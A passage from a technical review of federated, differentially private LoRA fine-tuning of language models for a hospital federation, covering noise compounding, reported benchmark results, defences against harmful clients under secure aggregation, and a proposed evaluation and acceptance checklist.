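- **What counts as one example.** If a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ covers a single note and a patient has ten notes, the guarantee for the patient is only about $\varepsilon = 10$. For preference data, a guarantee that covers replacing one pair with another also protects the label.
- **How many rounds it covers.** Every round releases more information. Yang, Kou and colleagues therefore define the guarantee over everything a client uploads during the whole run.
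- **Who the attacker is.** In *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models*, $\varepsilon$ applies to outsiders. For a server that receives individual updates, it is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{N/q}$, where $N$ is the number of clients and $q$ is the share taking part in each round. With 20 clients and $q = 0.2$, the factor is 10, so $\varepsilon = 1$ for outsiders becomes 10 for the server.

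Secure aggregation helps with the last of these, because the server then receives only a sum that contains several clients' noise.

### Why noise on both LoRA matrices compounds

With LoRA, clients add noise to $B$ and $A$, but the model uses their product. If $N$ is the noise on $B$ and $M$ is the noise on $A$, the product becomes

$$(B+N)(A+M) = BA + BM + NA + NM$$

Only $BA$ is wanted. $BM$ and $NA$ are noise multiplied by a trained matrix, and $NM$ is noise multiplied by noise.

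Suppose each matrix is a single number, with $B = 2$, $A = 3$, $N = 0.5$ and $M = 0.4$. The correct product is 6, but the noise adds $BM = 0.8$, $NA = 1.5$ and $NM = 0.2$, so the noisy product is 8.5. If the noise doubles, $BM$ and $NA$ double to 1.6 and 3, but $NM$ quadruples to 0.8. In larger matrices, $NM$ typically exceeds $NA$ once the noise on $A$ is larger than $A$'s entries.

Adding noise to adapters can produce less total noise than adding it to the full model. In a test with a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* found that LoRA had less total noise when $\sigma$ was small, because an adapter has far fewer numbers to disturb. As $\sigma$ increased, $NM$ grew until LoRA had more. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) reports that a higher rank also increases the total noise.

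FFA-LoRA avoids the problem by freezing $A$, which makes $M$ zero and leaves only $NA$. *Fed-SB* (2025) freezes both matrices and trains a small square matrix between them, so it never multiplies two noisy matrices either. Both methods narrow the range of possible updates.

*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* proposes LA-LoRA, which trains $B$ and $A$ in alternate local steps so that no single step adds noise to both. Both matrices still accumulate noise over a round. LA-LoRA also smooths the noisy gradients by averaging neighbouring entries. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) criticises fixed schedules like LA-LoRA's and instead proposes choosing which matrix to train for each layer as training proceeds.

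*Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents FedASK, in which clients add noise only while training $B$. The server then reconstructs the average of the products $BA$ from compressed messages and splits it into a new $B$ and a new $A$. Both matrices can therefore change without any client multiplying noise by noise. The server needs only sums of these messages, so FedASK should also work with secure aggregation.

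### Measured losses in quality

Wen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on general knowledge after training it on Dolly-15k, and Llama-2-13B on school mathematics after training it on worked solutions. The table shows scores in percent.

| | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 6$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: plain averaging | 45.1 | 43.3 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| MMLU: FFA-LoRA | 46.0 | 42.8 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
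| MMLU: FedASK | 46.2 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K: plain averaging | 48.5 | 19.3 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K: FFA-LoRA | 48.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| GSM8K: FedASK | 50.0 | 27.7 | 24.8 | 22.7 |

The losses on MMLU are small, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, so it is a weak measure of what the models learned from the clients. On GSM8K, private training at $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered the score of plain averaging by 33 points and that of even FedASK by 27. Wen and colleagues give no score for the untuned model, so it isn't clear whether private training improved it.

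Most of the drop on GSM8K had already occurred at $\varepsilon = 6$, and the much stronger guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered the score by only about 4 to 6 more points. Clipping or poorly tuned training settings may therefore have contributed as much to the drop as the noise did.

Performance drops much less on text classification. With RoBERTa-base and $\varepsilon = 1$, *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* reports the following averages over four tasks.

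| | No privacy | $\varepsilon = 1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on both matrices | 85.9 | 84.3 | 1.6 |
| FFA-LoRA | 86.8 | 85.1 | 1.7 |
| RoLoRA | 87.5 | 85.8 | 1.7 |
| LA-LoRA | 88.4 | 86.6 | 1.8 |

LA-LoRA scores highest, but its advantage is the same without privacy protection. All four methods lose about the same amount when protection is added, so compounded noise evidently did little harm here. It seems to matter more for images. On a dataset with 100 image categories, adding noise to both matrices cut accuracy from 83.2% to 56.0%, while LA-LoRA's accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 74.6%.

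For MNLI, the largest of the four text datasets, the noise used to reach $\varepsilon = 1$ had a standard deviation of 0.195 times the clipping length. One example can shift a batch's sum by up to the full clipping length, about five times that standard deviation. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumptions that each example is rarely used and that outsiders don't see individual steps.

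*SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides each client's adapter into a shared part and a private part, and adds noise only to the shared part. With LLaMA-7B, eight clients and ranks from 4 to 32, a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ lowered scores by 2.0 to 4.3 points on QNLI and by 0.8 to 2.6 points on QQP. However, the private part learns from every example without noise and then affects the gradients of the shared part. Clipping individual gradients may therefore not limit the influence of one example, so the method's privacy guarantee needs a more careful proof.

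For the hospitals, the evidence suggests that differential privacy causes an acceptable loss of performance when a model sorts notes into categories. How much it would degrade discharge summaries is unknown, but the GSM8K results are a reason to test this before promising patients differential privacy. None of these experiments covers federated preference training.

### Inspecting updates while keeping them secret

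Safe-FedLLM's probe needs each client's adapter, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. Older defences such as Krum have the same problem because they compare individual updates. Differential privacy doesn't hide the adapters, but its noise could make the probe less accurate.

| | What the defence has to examine | Works with secure aggregation | Stops a malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
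| FedDetox | the client's prompts, on its own device | yes | no, because the client can skip the filter |
| Safe-FedLLM | each client's adapter | no | often |
| Safety training after aggregation | only the combined model | yes | no, but it repairs much of the damage |

Safety training after aggregation is the most useful of the three when updates must stay secret, because it needs neither individual updates nor the clients' cooperation. FedDetox can reduce the damage the server has to repair.

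A federation that also wants to identify harmful clients has several possible compromises, each with its own cost.

The server can use secure aggregation within small groups of clients and inspect each group's sum. If 100 clients form groups of 10 and three harmful clients are in different groups, rejecting those groups also removes 27 honest clients. Groups of five would reduce that number to 12, but each update would then be hidden among only five. Mixing updates also makes a harmful one harder to recognise, and Tao and colleagues tested their probe only on individual clients.

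**Limiting each client's influence.** Clients can prove cryptographically that the length of their hidden updates is within an agreed limit. If the limit is 1 and a client has 10% of the weight, it can move the shared model by at most 0.1 per round. This prevents a client from suddenly taking over the model, but an update within the limit can still be harmful.

An independent auditor or a protected area of a computer chip could run the probe and pass only the weighted sum to the server. Clients would then have to trust the auditor or the chip's manufacturer instead of the server.

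Three hospitals could reasonably choose an auditor because they already know one another, secure aggregation gives them limited protection, and a contract can specify what the auditor may keep. With a million phones, it is more practical to filter data on each device and repair the combined model.

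## Testing whether the trained model is good enough

After training, the hospitals have to decide whether to use the model. A single score isn't enough to decide, because they also need to know how the model scored before training. A score of 70% on a medical exam is an improvement if the model started at 50%, but a decline if it started at 75%.

### Four comparisons

A fair test compares the trained model with up to four others, and each comparison answers a different question.

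| Compared with | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The untouched base model, with a good prompt | whether training helped at all |
| Local training | whether a hospital gained by joining |
| Centralised training | the cost of keeping the data apart |
| The SFT model before preference training | whether the preference stage helped |

The hospitals can't run the centralised comparison on their own records, because they are federating to avoid pooling those records. They can do a trial run of the comparison on public data.

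Most of the main studies leave out at least one comparison. Two of these studies are *FlowerTune* (Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues, 2025), which compares 26 base models after federated SFT, and *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, which tests Fed-MedLoRA, a method for extracting facts from clinical notes.

| | Untouched base | Local | Centralised | SFT model before preference training |
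|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | yes | yes | yes | no preference stage |
| OpenFedLLM | no | yes | no | yes |
| FedLLM-Bench | no | yes | no | yes |
| FlowerTune | no | no | no | no preference stage |
| Sherpa.ai benchmark | no | yes | yes | no preference stage |
| Fed-MedLoRA | yes | yes | yes | no preference stage |

The model before tuning is the easiest baseline to include because it requires no training, but four of the six studies omit it from their SFT results. Zhang, Hu and Xu included it in their tests of Fed-PLoRA, so they could report that tuning raised the average score on financial tasks by about 13 points.

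### Why beating local training is weak evidence

A federated model can beat a locally trained one simply because the local one is bad. In OpenFedLLM's general experiment, Ye and colleagues measured 45.1% on MMLU for FedAvg and 38.7% for local training. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 45.3% for the base model before any tuning. The test set-ups may differ, but the most likely explanation is that local training made the model lose some of its knowledge, while federated training didn't add any.

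The local model may have trained for too long. If it also ran for 200 rounds of 10 steps in batches of 16, it went through its roughly 1,000 examples 32 times. A typical federated client went through its own examples about three times. Stopping the local run earlier might have removed much of the gap.

In the Fed-MedLoRA experiments, federated training scored 0.860 (F1) at finding relations between medical terms in notes from MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records, while single-site training scored 0.648. But the single-site score is an average over models from every site, including one that never trained on MIMIC-III notes. A hospital deciding whether to join would want to compare the shared model with one trained on its own notes, and that gap is probably smaller.

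A fair local baseline is a model trained on a hospital's own data until its validation score stops improving, then tested on the same questions as the shared model.

### What to measure

**Accuracy on the clients' own tasks** matters most. For extraction, the Fed-MedLoRA tests use a strict score and a lenient one. If a doctor marked "severe chest pain" and the model marks "chest pain", only the lenient score counts it as correct. At finding medical terms in one set of notes, GPT-4o without tuning got a strict score of 0.602 and a lenient score of 0.834, while the best federated model got a strict score of 0.866. Much of GPT-4o's shortfall therefore came from errors in where a phrase begins and ends, which a few examples in the prompt might partly fix.

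Knowledge tests such as MMLU are better for detecting damage from training than for measuring its success. In FedLLM-Bench, Ye and colleagues used MMLU and the programming test HumanEval mainly to check for damage. These tests can also be too insensitive to compare training methods. Franklin found that such benchmarks couldn't distinguish between methods when training TinyLlama, and used the loss on unseen instructions instead. Loss is more sensitive, but a lower loss doesn't mean that doctors will find the summaries more useful.

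**Refusals** need to be measured on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful ones. Suppose a hospital's staff ask 1,000 questions a week, two of them harmful. One model refuses 95% of harmful questions and 1% of harmless ones, and another refuses 99% and 10%. The second model refuses about four more harmful questions a year than the first, but also about 90 more harmless ones every week. Neither FedLLM-Bench nor OpenFedLLM measured wrongful refusals.

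**Scores for each client** are necessary because an average can hide a loss. If three hospitals' local models all score 80% and the shared model scores 88%, 86% and 74%, the average rises by 2.7 points while the third hospital's score falls by 6. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) has a good range of tests and a centralised reference, but it reports the mean across clients. Papers should report the worst client's score next to the mean, as the survey experiments on fairness do for groups.

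### How fragile a judged score can be

Conversation quality can't be checked against an answer key, so most studies ask a strong language model to grade the responses. FedIT's evaluation used only 20 questions, and the federated model's score varied by almost 3 points depending on which model it was compared with. Zhang and colleagues averaged three ratings per pair, which reduces randomness from the grading but not from the choice of questions.

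The centralised model's lead of 11.5 points over 20 questions is less than 0.6 points per question. If the difference between two models' scores on each question has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the total is 2 × √20 = 8.9, so a lead of 11.5 could easily be chance. The same is true of the federated model's lead over the local ones. With 200 questions and the same average difference, the lead would be 115 and the standard error 28, which would be convincing.

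In one published example, the federated and centralised models were asked what would have happened if Isaac Newton had focused on biology. The federated model's answer was identical to the first two sentences of the centralised model's, which then added two more sentences with almost no new content. Any difference in their grades would have come from those extra sentences.

Scores also depend on the judge. Alpaca-7B's Vicuna score was 1.2 points higher with Spadea and Seneviratne's judge than with FedLLM-Bench's. That difference is larger than the 0.75 points that federated preference training added in FedLLM-Bench, so judged scores are comparable only within one experiment. In a careful test, the judge also compares each pair of answers in both orders, and doctors grade a sample.

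### FedLLM-Bench and data from real users

Before FedLLM-Bench, researchers usually made clients by cutting up one dataset. Ye and colleagues instead grouped examples by the person who produced them.

| Dataset | Clients | Examples | Average per client | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Aya | 38 | 25,513 | 671 | annotators writing in eight languages |
| Fed-ChatbotIT | 237 | 6,166 | 26 | Chatbot Arena users |
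| Fed-WildChat | 100 | 52,703 | 527 | ChatGPT conversations, grouped by IP address |
| Fed-ChatbotPA (preferences) | 747 | 9,508 | 13 | Chatbot Arena users |

The clients are much less alike than in a random split. In Fed-Aya, the standard deviation of client size is 815 examples, which is larger than the average client size. Clients also differ in language, text length and what they ask for.

Federated training still beat local training on average after the change, but the ranking of algorithms was different. SCAFFOLD and FedYogi had looked best on OpenFedLLM's general data, but plain FedAvg scored highest on every measure on Fed-WildChat's longer conversations. The next table shows who gains from federated training under the real split, using GPT-4's grades out of 10 on Fed-Aya. The local score for each language comes from one client who writes in it.

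| | Local | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.55 | 2.50 | 2.65 |
| English | 7.20 | 8.00 | 7.75 |
| Spanish | 5.55 | 5.50 | 6.30 |
| French | 4.20 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| Portuguese | 3.85 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| Russian | 4.50 | 5.65 | 6.35 |
| Telugu | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| Chinese | 4.95 | 5.25 | 4.90 |
| Mean | 4.26 | 4.90 | 4.97 |

FedAvg helped speakers of six languages and made almost no difference in Arabic and Spanish. SCAFFOLD has the higher mean, so a federation that looked only at the mean would choose it, but FedAvg is better for Telugu, the worst-served language. The differences are small, though, and nearly all the grades are multiples of 0.05, which suggests about 20 questions per language.

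FedLLM-Bench differs from a real federation in three ways. Ye and colleagues removed people with few examples, although federated training still beat local training when these people were restored to Fed-WildChat. Several people can share an IP address, so a client identified by one may not be a single person. In the two chat datasets for SFT, people wrote the instructions but chatbots wrote the responses, so these clients hold less human expertise than a hospital would.

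### FlowerTune and the choice of base model

FlowerTune covers general knowledge, finance, medicine and programming. Its tests used 10 to 50 simulated clients, each holding an equal share of public data, and a fifth of the clients took part in each of 15 rounds. The lead author and several co-authors work at Flower Labs, which makes the Flower framework used in the tests.

The table shows average scores in percent. The last row gives the range across FedAvg, FedProx, FedAvgM and FlexLoRA with one base model.

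| | General | Finance | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.5 | 37.2 | 57.9 | 31.9 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 53.0 | 84.2 | 62.3 | 53.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5 | 45.8 | 37.4 | 53.2 |
| Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.0 | 55.2 | 13.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four algorithms | 37.1–42.9 | 65.4–68.3 | 22.7–25.0 | 43.5–46.8 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the base model matters far more than the aggregation method, and the results clearly support this. A team with limited time should compare base models first.

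The individual scores are harder to trust. Llama3.2-1B-Instruct got 1% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%, so it must usually have failed to give an answer that could be scored. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 50% of the C++ problems but only 19% of HumanEval's Python ones, which also looks like a formatting problem. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 83.5% on HumanEval for the untouched 14-billion-parameter version. That model is twice the size and the test set-up differs, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that tuning did harm. Without scores for the untouched models, FlowerTune can't show whether federated training improved any of them. It also trained all the models with the same settings, which may have suited some of them badly.

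### The Sherpa.ai health and finance benchmark

*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* comes from Sherpa.ai, which sells federated learning and ran the tests on its own platform. Because the company has a commercial interest in the result, the weak points deserve attention. One clear strength of the design is that the local, federated and centralised models all made four passes over their data.

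The table shows published results averaged over nine models for the two medical tests and seven for the two financial ones. Each number is the federated model's lead in percentage points. In the last column, the local and federated models each use whichever of LoRA, QLoRA and IA3 scored best.

| | Over centralised, LoRA | Over local, LoRA | Over local, best adapter for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −0.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
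| MedMCQA | −2.2 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Financial PhraseBank | −2.1 | 21.3 | 16.2 |
| FiQA-SA | 0.4 | 19.7 | 11.2 |

Federated training came within about 2 points of centralised training on average, which is a strong result. Its lead over local training is less reliable. On FiQA-SA, which tests the sentiment of financial headlines and posts, the lead shrinks by almost half when the local models can use a different adapter. With Qwen3-4B, it falls from 23 points to 3, because local training scored 65.5% with LoRA but 85.4% with IA3, while the best federated score was 88.5%.

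A likely reason is that IA3's few parameters have less capacity to memorise each client's uneven mix of labels. Real clients would also try more than one setting. Some of the lead remains in every row, but the unusual split by answer label probably still inflates it. The benchmark also doesn't test the models before fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the accuracy they already had.

### Whether the benefit survives stronger base models

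Federated training helped a stronger base model about as much as a weaker one when Ye and colleagues repeated the Fed-WildChat experiment with Mistral-7B instead of Llama2-7B. FedAvg's average lead over local training was 1.06 points with Mistral and 1.00 with Llama. The benefit might have shrunk with Mistral, because a stronger model has already learned much of what the clients' data could add. But Mistral with local training (6.34) also scored slightly higher than Llama with federated training (6.23), so changing the base model helped as much as federating with 99 other clients. Both models date from 2023, and even the largest models in FlowerTune have only 24 billion parameters.

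Strong pretraining seems to reduce the performance lost by keeping data separate. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, federated training matched centralised training for a model pretrained on over 10,000 hours of robot data (97.5% and 97.0% success). For the weaker SmolVLA, federated training fell 14.75 points short of centralised training. The paper attributes this to well-pretrained models needing only small updates, which average well.

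The amount of local data also matters. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained models on event sequences from 122,251 intensive-care stays in three health systems. The models predict clinical events, not text. Federated training came close to centralised training, mostly within 5 to 10 rounds. But centralised training was only modestly better than training on all of one system's data, and its advantage shrank as local data accumulated.

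Federated training is therefore most promising for clients with little data and for knowledge that isn't in any public text, such as a hospital's own abbreviations or the format of its letters. For general medical knowledge, switching to a newer base model may be more worthwhile. Whenever a stronger model comes out, the hospitals should test it with a good prompt before planning another federated run.

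### Simulated clients and real ones

All the main benchmarks simulated their clients. OpenFedLLM's SFT experiments ran on one graphics card, and the Sherpa.ai tests ran on one machine with four cards. AI4EOSC, a European research-computing project, also used a single card to train the model that topped FlowerTune's medical leaderboard. Fed-MedLoRA is more realistic, because its notes come from different institutions with different writing habits. But four of its five sets of notes were existing research datasets that one team could hold in one place. The fifth, from Yale New Haven Health, represents a new hospital and contains 291 sentences from four patients.

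There seems to be no published case of separate organisations jointly instruction-tuning a language model and putting it to use. Federated learning in medicine more broadly also has a gap between research and use. *Enhancing Privacy-Preserving Learning for Biomedical Applications with Large-Scale Distributed Data*, a post by researchers in the field, describes most federated learning research as simulated, and *Federated learning in healthcare* (2026) reviews the gap between simulation and deployment.

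Real hospitals have formed federations to train other kinds of model. Lifebit, which sells software for such federations, describes EXAM, a model that 20 institutions in several countries trained during the pandemic to predict patients' need for oxygen. EXAM shows that hospitals can organise such a project, but it provides little evidence about the memory, traffic and safety problems of language models.

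A simulation leaves out dropped connections, incompatible software and slow approvals. It also lets researchers see every client's data, clean it in the same way and easily try many settings. In a real federation, every hospital has to do another run each time a setting fails. Published scores are therefore probably higher than a first attempt in a real federation would achieve.

### An acceptance checklist

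The hospitals should agree on the tests and limits before training starts, because a disappointing result is easy to excuse afterwards. Each hospital can test the model on its own premises and report only the counts. Test notes should come from patients who don't appear in the training data.

The tests also have to be large enough. Using 400 notes instead of 200 cuts the standard error of an accuracy near 80% from about 3 percentage points to 2. If no failures occur in $n$ independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so 300 tests without a failure rule out a rate much above 1%.

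The order below puts cheap, automatic tests first and saves the doctors' time for models that pass them. The percentages are suggestions.

| | What to measure | On whose data | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of answers in the agreed format | each hospital's test notes | over 1% are unusable |
| 2 | Accuracy, compared with the best available base model and a good prompt | each hospital's test notes | there is no clear gain |
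| 3 | Accuracy, compared with a well-tuned local model | each hospital's test notes, reported separately | a hospital does clearly worse (it keeps its local model) |
| 4 | General knowledge and skills | public tests | scores fall by more than the margin of error |
| 5 | Refusal of harmful requests | public requests and some that the hospitals write | the rate is below the agreed floor or the starting model's |
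| 6 | Refusal of legitimate questions, including some about overdoses | questions from each hospital's staff | over 2% get a refusal |
| 7 | Completion of training notes from their opening words | training notes, at the hospital that owns them | the model reveals any patient's details |
| 8 | Blind comparison with the SFT model | summaries of each hospital's letters, judged by its doctors | doctors don't prefer the new model (the SFT model becomes the candidate) |
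| 9 | Invented facts, missing allergies and wrong doses | the same summaries, checked against the letters | serious errors are more common than in doctors' own summaries |
| 10 | Accuracy and refusals at a new site | a hospital outside the federation | results fall sharply (only members may use the model) |

If the SFT model becomes the candidate at step 8, it has to pass the other tests too. Further training or a new private adapter changes the model, so testing restarts at step 1 after either one.
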